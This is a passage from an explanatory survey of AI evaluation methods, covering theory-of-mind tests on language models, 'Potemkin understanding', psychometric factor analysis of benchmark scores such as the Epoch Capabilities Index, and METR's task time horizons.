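Failing the altered stories is evidence against theory of mind only if people who have it get them right. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this with 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models again did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than the people. That difference needs explaining, but the people's failures undermine the assumption that anyone with theory of mind would find these changes trivial.

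A story about a transparent bag also tests knowledge about objects. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This at most partly excuses GPT-3.5's failure, since the story stated that one could see what was inside, and seeing doesn't matter in the version where Sam can't read.

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test, using both new and published items. The whole study involved 1,907 people. People and models did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about matters such as misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. Llama 2 did better than people on the faux pas test, getting every item right in all but one run.

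In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. Its low score had come from its tendency not to commit to an answer. Llama 2's high score, by contrast, overstated its ability. The correct answer to the original question is always "no", so a model that tends to say people don't know things will score well. Further tests suggested that Llama 2 was doing this.

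### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. Most favourable studies test for the first, while studies with altered stories try to test for the second. Both sets of results can be correct, because different computations can produce the same answers.

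The second claim is hard to test because psychologists disagree about what people compute. In one theory, people have a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and use it to work backwards from what someone does to what they believe. In another, people imagine what they would do in the other person's place. In a third, they connect visible cues to mental states more directly. An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model works the way people do must first say which of these theories the test is based on.

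Hu and colleagues favour tests of this second kind, including ones that change the situation but keep the principle. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which someone takes the shortest route over a bridge, then be tested on scenes in which the shortest route is through a hole in a wall. Success on these would be better evidence that the model had learned a general principle than success on more scenes with bridges.

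They also warn that adding complications can make a test worse. A model might fail a long story because it loses track of the characters, even if it can attribute beliefs to them. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem, and when they simplified their tasks, they found signs of theory of mind in children who had seemed too young for it.

Putting a test into writing can also cause problems because an apparently irrelevant sentence can change what a sensible reader infers. In a live demonstration, nobody needs to mention that Sam can't taste popcorn through a closed bag. A reader who sees this in a story may wonder why the writer included it and draw some further conclusion.

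### Newer tests

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested language models on statements about nested mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows", and collected new data from adults for comparison. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and did better than adults on statements with six layers of mental states. But keeping six layers in mind may strain a person's memory more than a model's, so this result need not mean that GPT-4 understands other minds better than adults do.

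*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with a game. Two language models are each given a profession, and both are given the same four words. They must choose the same word without communicating. If one is a surgeon and the other a gardener, the words might be "scalpel", "rose", "gloves" and "time". The researchers worked out in advance which word the players should choose, depending on the information they have.

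| What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Both know the other's profession | The word related to both, "gloves" |
| Only the surgeon knows the other's profession | The gardener's word, "rose" |
| Neither knows the other's profession | The word related to neither, "time" |

In the second case, the surgeon must recognise that the gardener has no reason to think of scalpels, and the gardener must expect the surgeon to allow for this. All the players also know who has been told what.

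Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models scored only 20 to 30 per cent in the second case. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time. Apart from a lightweight Gemini model, the other 13 were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about other leading models.

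Rocca and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to confusion between what a player knows and what its partner knows. They base this on the models' written reasoning, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written the scenarios. A further weakness is that the researchers derived the correct words by argument, although the best choice in a coordination game is whatever the other player is likely to choose. If most people in the third case picked a word other than "time", a player who chose "time" would lose, however sound the reasoning. Results from human players would help settle which choices should count as failures.

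### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why a short test can work for people and fail for models. An exam includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it can still show whether a student understands the concept, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

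Suppose that everyone has one of three beliefs about haiku in English. Some people know that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some believe that the middle line has 8, and some think that any three lines will do. An examiner could then identify the people who understand haiku by showing everyone a single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, because only those who know the rule would reject it. A model might also reject this poem, but it might reject half of all genuine haiku as well. The examiner's question was not designed to catch that mistake, because no person in this example makes it.

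To make this precise, let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each one as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. If *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have, a keystone set *S* is a minimal set of examples for which

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

A model has what Mancoridis and colleagues call Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, if it answers every question in the keystone set *S* correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The researchers show that a keystone test is valid for models if the possible interpretations of the concept are the same for models as for people. This condition is stronger than necessary. Models could misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, and the test would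 still be valid if its questions exposed every such misunderstanding.

For their main experiment, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used the definition of each concept as its keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could apply the concepts they had defined correctly.

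| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

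These results show that a model's ability to define a concept is a poor guide to whether it can use it, at least for the models tested, which all date from 2024 or early 2025. They are weaker evidence that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors. Yet many students can define a sonnet without being able to write one. The researchers recognised that giving one definition may be too easy a test of understanding, so they also required correct answers to several questions about examples. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on further questions.

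They also tried a test that needs no human marking. After a model answered a question from the MMLU exam correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. Some answers were deliberately wrong, so a model could not do well by approving everything. The average Potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31 per cent of the marks were wrong or inconsistent with the answers.

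Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because a model may approve its own mistakes. But a model might also make a slip in arithmetic or write an ambiguous question while understanding the concept. In their other check, a model produces an example and later judges whether it fits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least consistent on that check, yet they had two of the three lowest rates on the automated test. The two procedures evidently do not measure the same lack of understanding.

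### The case against human tests

Tom Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests...* (2026, first released in 2025) that evaluators should develop tests specifically for AI. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their more technical argument concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test relate to the underlying trait in the same way in different groups. In a simple model, a person's answer to question *i* is

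*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a baseline, εᵢ is noise and λᵢ, the loading, shows how strongly the answer reflects the trait. If the loading differs between people and models, the same score can't be assumed to mean the same thing.

Sühr and colleagues examined the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" from a personality questionnaire. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6 per cent.

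This comparison has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The human figure describes differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 figure describes random differences between repeated runs of one model. One person who took the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. The low loading therefore doesn't prove that models lack personality, but it does mean the usual interpretation of the score for people needs separate support for models.

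Average personality scores provide little of that support. Human averages are often near 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the questionnaire reverses the scoring of some statements. A model that always answered 4 would score 4 on ordinary statements and 2 on reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, it would average 3, which is typical of people, even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

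Hu and colleagues are less opposed to giving models human tests. They recommend measuring how well people do on every altered item and adding controls for other demands, such as following a long story. Without these steps, evaluators may count an error as proof that a model lacks theory of mind, even when people who have it make the same error.

A stricter standard can still be right for deciding whether a system is safe to use. If a chatbot misreads a distressed person, the harm is just as great even if some people would have made the same mistake. Hu and colleagues accept demanding tests for such uses, but for scientific questions they want tests that isolate theory of mind from everything else a model needs to answer correctly.

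## One number for general capability

Some evaluators go beyond particular traits, such as theory of mind and open-mindedness, and borrow an idea from psychology to give each model one number for its general capability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this sense concerns how abilities correlate, not just how many there are. If language models that were good at law were no better than the rest at physics, there would be no *g* among them, however many subjects each had mastered.

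### From correlations to a factor

Suppose a researcher has scores for several hundred models on three benchmarks and finds these correlations.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

She can summarise them with principal component analysis. She first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. She then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The weights are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, and the weighted sum has a variance of 2.4. This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance, so one number per model preserves most of the information in the three scores.

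Finally, she names the component. She may call it "general capability", but the calculation supports that name no more than "model size", "year of release" or "skill at answering test questions".

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) compares this method with factor analysis, which starts from a model of how scores arise:

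x = Lf + e.

Here *x* is the list of a model's benchmark scores, *f* contains a few latent factors, *L* contains each benchmark's loadings on those factors, and *e* is the error specific to each benchmark. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so if one benchmark has confusing instructions, the resulting errors become part of the components. A factor model can assign them to that benchmark instead.

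Correlations can also show whether narrower abilities should be treated as distinct. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more closely with each other than with a history quiz, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It built a single index because this gap is small.

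Part of that agreement comes from mixing old and new models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Vocabulary and shoe size correlate among schoolchildren of mixed ages for the same reason. If differences between years made up two thirds of the variance on each of two benchmarks, their correlation would be 0.67 even if scores on the two were unrelated among models from the same year.

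### Three factors or one

Kearns describes two early studies that reached different answers. One, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, analysed 29 language models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They extracted three factors and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, based on the tasks that went with each. The fit was poor by the usual standards of social science, and they attributed this to the small number of models. The comprehension factor covered tasks ranging from factual recall to deduction and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so "size" might have been an equally good name for it.

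Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 591 language models from a public leaderboard. They first used a theory of human abilities to group the benchmarks into categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no factor model with those categories fitted acceptably. The factor model that did fit had one factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and a second that affected every benchmark and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. They called the second factor Artificial General Ability.

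Their paper's subtitle asks whether the results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement. A model trained on more text might do better in every subject without learning a new one any faster. Chollet defines intelligence as skill divided by experience, so by his definition that model would have achieved more without being more intelligent.

The two studies conflict less than their factor counts suggest. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a further round of factor analysis could have placed a general factor above all three. The number of factors a researcher reports depends partly on the tasks, the models and the rules for deciding when to stop the analysis.

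### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because the best scores soon approach 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by comparing models through a chain of overlapping benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

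It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In a common version, the chance that test-taker *j* answers question *i* correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the test-taker's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is a slope that determines how quickly the chance rises with ability.

The words "ability" and "difficulty" mean less here than in ordinary speech. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. A question counts as difficult if the test-takers in the sample tend to get it wrong, whatever the reason, so one with a mistake in its answer key could look harder than any other.

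Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats each benchmark as if it were one question. A model's capability replaces θ, and the formula gives the model's expected score on the whole benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73 per cent on the first and 27 per cent on the second, which places it 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's. Model B has taken only the second benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so it must be 20 points more capable than model A. The formula predicts that model B would score 95 per cent on the first benchmark.

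Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how far a model is above or below a benchmark. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

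Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a value of 125.8. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The two values are only roughly comparable because they come from different editions of the index, and Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Putting the values back into the formula for two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a test of unusual machine-learning problems), shows what the rise means.

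| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 125.8 (GPT-4) | 17% | 2% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 85% | 99% |

These are predictions from fitted curves, not the models' actual scores. The two benchmarks differ only in slope, which is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so predicted scores rise much faster with the index on ARC-AGI.

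### What a point on the index is worth

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the statistical model, this means that a ten-point rise multiplies an AI model's odds of success on WeirdML by about 2.2 and on ARC-AGI by about 8.2, whatever its starting score.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. The spacing between models on Epoch's index depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve of the same basic shape. If someone replaced every capability *C* with exp(C/20) and adjusted the curves to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but a steady rise on the old scale would look like accelerating growth on the new one. The ranking of the models would not change, so it is safer to rely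 on than the spacing.

Lewis also points out that benchmark makers respond to the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of the same period were especially good at. A general scale built from those benchmarks would favour those models. This could explain some of the faster rise since 2024, though the models may also have improved faster.

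Epoch AI sometimes describes its index as a summary of benchmark scores and sometimes as a measure of what produces them. Its FAQ says that index values are meaningless by themselves and warns that a specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. But the FAQ also compares the index to an IQ test and says it targets "a broad, underlying capability". In a chart that converts index values into expected scores, Epoch writes that on a steep curve "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". The values on that chart's horizontal axis are calculated from benchmark scores, so they can't explain those scores.

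### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind an earlier edition of the index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all the main benchmarks had similar positive weights on it, between 0.19 and 0.30. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the analyst filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are, because each filled-in score follows the pattern of the known ones.

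A second component was only just distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and building a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to video understanding, a visual test and the hardest mathematics. The analyst first described it as strength at tasks for agents combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the same results said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

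Claudiness probably reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and agents, and nobody would suppose that each model contains a quantity of it that causes its scores. The analyst found the first component by the same calculation, and its more dignified name isn't evidence that it has a different status.

Epoch's analyst considers two explanations for the first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, success depends on many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. The analyst acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a strong focus on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

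### Thomson's model

The same problem arose in the dispute over Spearman's *g*. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate as Spearman's theory requires even if no general ability exists.

Suppose that the mind has *N* small, independent skills, where *N* is large, and that each test draws on a random half of them. A person's score is the sum of their levels on the skills that the test uses. If every skill has a variance of 1, a test's scores have a variance of N/2. Two tests have about a quarter of the skills in common, so the covariance between them is about N/4, and their expected correlation is

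(N/4) / (N/2) = 0.5.

With six such tests, the correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and about 0.5 everywhere else. The first component weights all six tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. It accounts for 3.5/6, or 58 per cent, of the total variance, while each of the other five accounts for about 8 per cent. A researcher who plotted these shares would see one large component and five small ones, and might well conclude that a general ability underlies the tests.

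A theory with a real general ability predicts the same matrix. If each score is an equal mixture of *g* and something specific to the test, all the correlations are again 0.5. More people or more precise scores would not distinguish the two theories, because both predict the same correlations. A higher correlation would not favour *g* either. Tests that each drew on 73 per cent of the skills would have correlations of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among their benchmarks.

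A person with high levels on most of the small skills can reasonably be called generally able, but general ability is then the total of the skills and can't be what produces them. The difference matters to a developer who wants to improve an AI model. If there is one underlying ability, training on any demanding task that uses it should help on all the others, whereas in Thomson's model, training helps only on tests that use the skills it has improved.

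A developer could therefore learn more by training a model further in one field and measuring its progress in distant ones than by compiling another table of correlations. Epoch also suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not prepared for, correlate with scores on the others. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

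### Gould's charge and the value of prediction

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused its defenders of reification, or mistaking a summary of correlations for a thing in the head. He also stressed that the same correlations can be summarized in other ways. Factors are like axes drawn through a cloud of points, and a researcher can rotate them without changing how well they fit the data. Thurstone had done so and found several separate abilities where Spearman had found one dominant factor.

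Gould's argument shows that a general factor is not enough to establish a general ability, but neither his argument nor Thomson's model rules one out. A factor can also predict well whatever underlies it. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The first accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and all three for 96.7 per cent. The researchers used these components to predict results on harder tasks, including some on which Wei and colleagues had reported sudden jumps. They fitted the predictions to weaker models and extended them to stronger ones, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or number of parameters.

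High correlations between test scores may be all that matters to someone who wants to know roughly how the next general-purpose model will do on a familiar kind of test. The prediction is less secure for a model built differently. If the correlations are high because developers have worked on everything at once, a laboratory that spends its whole budget on coding will produce a model whose coding score is a poor predictor of its medical score.

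### Four theories applied to the same answers

Estimates of a model's capability can depend on the statistical theory evaluators choose, even when they agree on the data. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every reported score presupposes such a theory, which usually goes unstated. They applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

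In classical test theory, a score is a true value plus random error, and capability is average accuracy. Item response theory replaces the average with an ability estimate that takes into account how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A cognitive diagnostic model lists separate skills and specifies which ones each question needs. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. In the basic version, a test-taker with all the required skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and one who lacks any of them can only guess. A Bayesian network also allows some skills to depend on others.

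The models answered questions from eight tasks, each question in 20 versions with different wording. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model was as accurate at picking the sarcastic sentence out of two as it was at saying whether any of five words belonged to a given category, and its ability estimate was lower for the sarcasm task. Jo and Wilson explain that the category questions were harder, so the same accuracy on them implied more ability.

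People would probably find it easy to say whether any of five words names an animal. "Harder" here means that the other models in the sample tended to fail. With only seven models, the estimates of difficulty must be rough. This result comes from one model on two tasks, but it follows from how the theory works, not from a peculiarity of that model.

The two theories with separate skills differed more strikingly in their estimates of social reasoning. The cognitive diagnostic model assumed that recommending films requires this skill, so when AI models did badly at the task, it could account for the failure only by lowering their social reasoning scores. The Bayesian network added two skills, world knowledge and retrieval. The poor recommendations could then be explained by a lack of world knowledge, and the network's estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher for the same answers.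 Jo and Wilson attribute the difference to world knowledge, though the two methods also differ in how they estimate the skills.

In both cases the researchers supplied the list of skills themselves. The scores don't show whether a model recommended the wrong film because it misjudged people's tastes or because it lacked information about the film. An evaluator could find out by asking the model about the films separately.

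Jo and Wilson also question the assumption, common to all four theories in their usual form, that errors are random. Accuracy on the original questions differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference varied with the model and the task. On a test of causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower on average over the rewordings. If a quirk of wording affects many questions in the same way, asking more of them will not average it out, and a factor analysis may count it as part of an ability. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators record choices such as wording on an Evaluation Card.

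### Separating size from capability

Language models differ from people in having a known design property, their number of parameters, that affects nearly all their scores. Kearns argues that a factor model that sees only the scores will rediscover size and present it as an ability. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" that puts size, capabilities and measurement error in separate places. For a language model with *n* parameters,

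f = w log n + u and x′ = Lf + e.

The capabilities *f* depend partly on size, through the weights *w*, and partly on everything else, *u*. These capabilities in turn determine the transformed scores *x′*, up to an error *e* for each benchmark. The transformation allows for lucky guesses and for an S-shaped relation between capability and accuracy.

Kearns fitted this model and several simpler ones, each with five factors, to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks.

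| Statistical model | Relation to scores | Includes size | Largest shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| Factor model on transformed scores | S-shaped | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | S-shaped | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion that disappears once size is included, and that Ilić and Gignac's general ability is best explained as a stand-in for scale. The middle row counts against that reading, because the dominant factor had already split into smaller ones when Kearns transformed the scores, before adding size to the analysis. Shares like these also depend on how the software rotates the factors, as one would expect from Gould's argument.

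Size also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. It accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in the dominant factor. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If size were the only thing the tasks had in common, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. But the number of parameters does not reflect the amount or quality of the training data, so a better measure of scale might explain more.

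Adding size improved the two statistics that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. Those two statistics are also calculated as if the 4,395 models were independent, but many models on public leaderboards are closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut their own sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. The improvement may therefore be less certain than these statistics suggest.

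The thesis also tests how well capability estimates predict scores on a task that was left out. Kearns removed one of the 19 tasks, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80 per cent of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the missing task. Kearns then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 per cent. Kearns repeated this for every task and compared the results with predictions from principal components, in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and from model size alone.

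| Method | Average squared error on the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64, given in the results chapter but not in the abstract). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison of the published errors is more sensitive, but it still gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. About 70 per cent of the total gap comes from a single task about the order of events in time. Both methods did far better than the number of parameters alone, so the capabilities carry additional information.

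Kearns calls the missing tasks out-of-distribution, but they are all multiple choice and come from one benchmark, so the test provides little evidence about open-ended work. Kearns still interprets the three main factors as capabilities that appear one after another as models grow, from simple counting and parsing, through common sense and sarcasm, to keeping track of many steps. Kearns labeled each factor by looking at which tasks went with it, much as Burnell and colleagues had named theirs. Kearns makes no causal claim for these labels, and suggests that researchers could test for causes by intervening on the circuits inside models.

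## METR's time horizon and the curve behind it

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates models by the time a person needs for a task. Readers already understand that unit, unlike a value of 150 on Epoch's index, which they can't interpret without knowing the index. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at a stated level, usually 50 per cent.

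### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it.

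METR recruited skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR had no usable times. AI agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every run as a success or a failure. For each model, it fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

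where *t* is the length of the task. The fitting procedure looks for the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The other parameter, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour one. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the curve is the same logistic S-shape that Epoch uses.

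Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method doesn't use release dates to fit the individual curves, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than an assumption.

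METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values from a larger suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

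In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The suite was already running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

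### How long a model can work alone

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the tracker, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for the tasks, not how long a model can work without supervision, as the term might suggest. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, partly because they write code in one go and look up less.

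A long unsupervised run can be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. If a model makes fewer mistakes, its time horizon rises while the time it spends on a given job falls.

The 50 per cent is also easy to misread as the chance of success on every task of a given length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether GPT-5 will succeed or fail at a two-hour job is therefore often nearly certain, but it can't be predicted from the job's length.

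In January 2026 METR published a list of limitations written by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought that many readers overstated the precision of the estimates and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Several items on the list directly address common interpretations of the estimates.

| Reading | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for that long | The horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace, with a 50 per cent success rate |
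| People can hand over any shorter task | Some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more, or is hard to check |
| The horizon applies to all kinds of work | For visual computer use, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the degree of automation | The remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human work to fix |
| Small differences between models matter | On the original suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

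METR also measured "human time" with professionals who, like new hires, didn't know the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon would be 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The sample was small, but it shows how much the horizon depends on whom METR timed.

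### From horizons to automation

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This estimate depends on conditions, including that the results carry over to real software work. They also noted that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, says the faster recent growth suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. For that to hold, growth would have to continue at a similar rate, carry over to work unlike METR's tasks, and reach some horizon at which a system counts as generally intelligent. None of METR's tasks involves collaboration, for example, although most projects that take people months do. The January list also warns that in one well-known forecasting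 model, changing a single poorly known parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the *New York Times* compared the plot to Moore's law, and the plot helped encourage calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Those calls may be right, but they need evidence about what models can do outside the suite, and a time horizon provides little.

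### Ord's half-life

A fitted curve can also turn into a theory of why models fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

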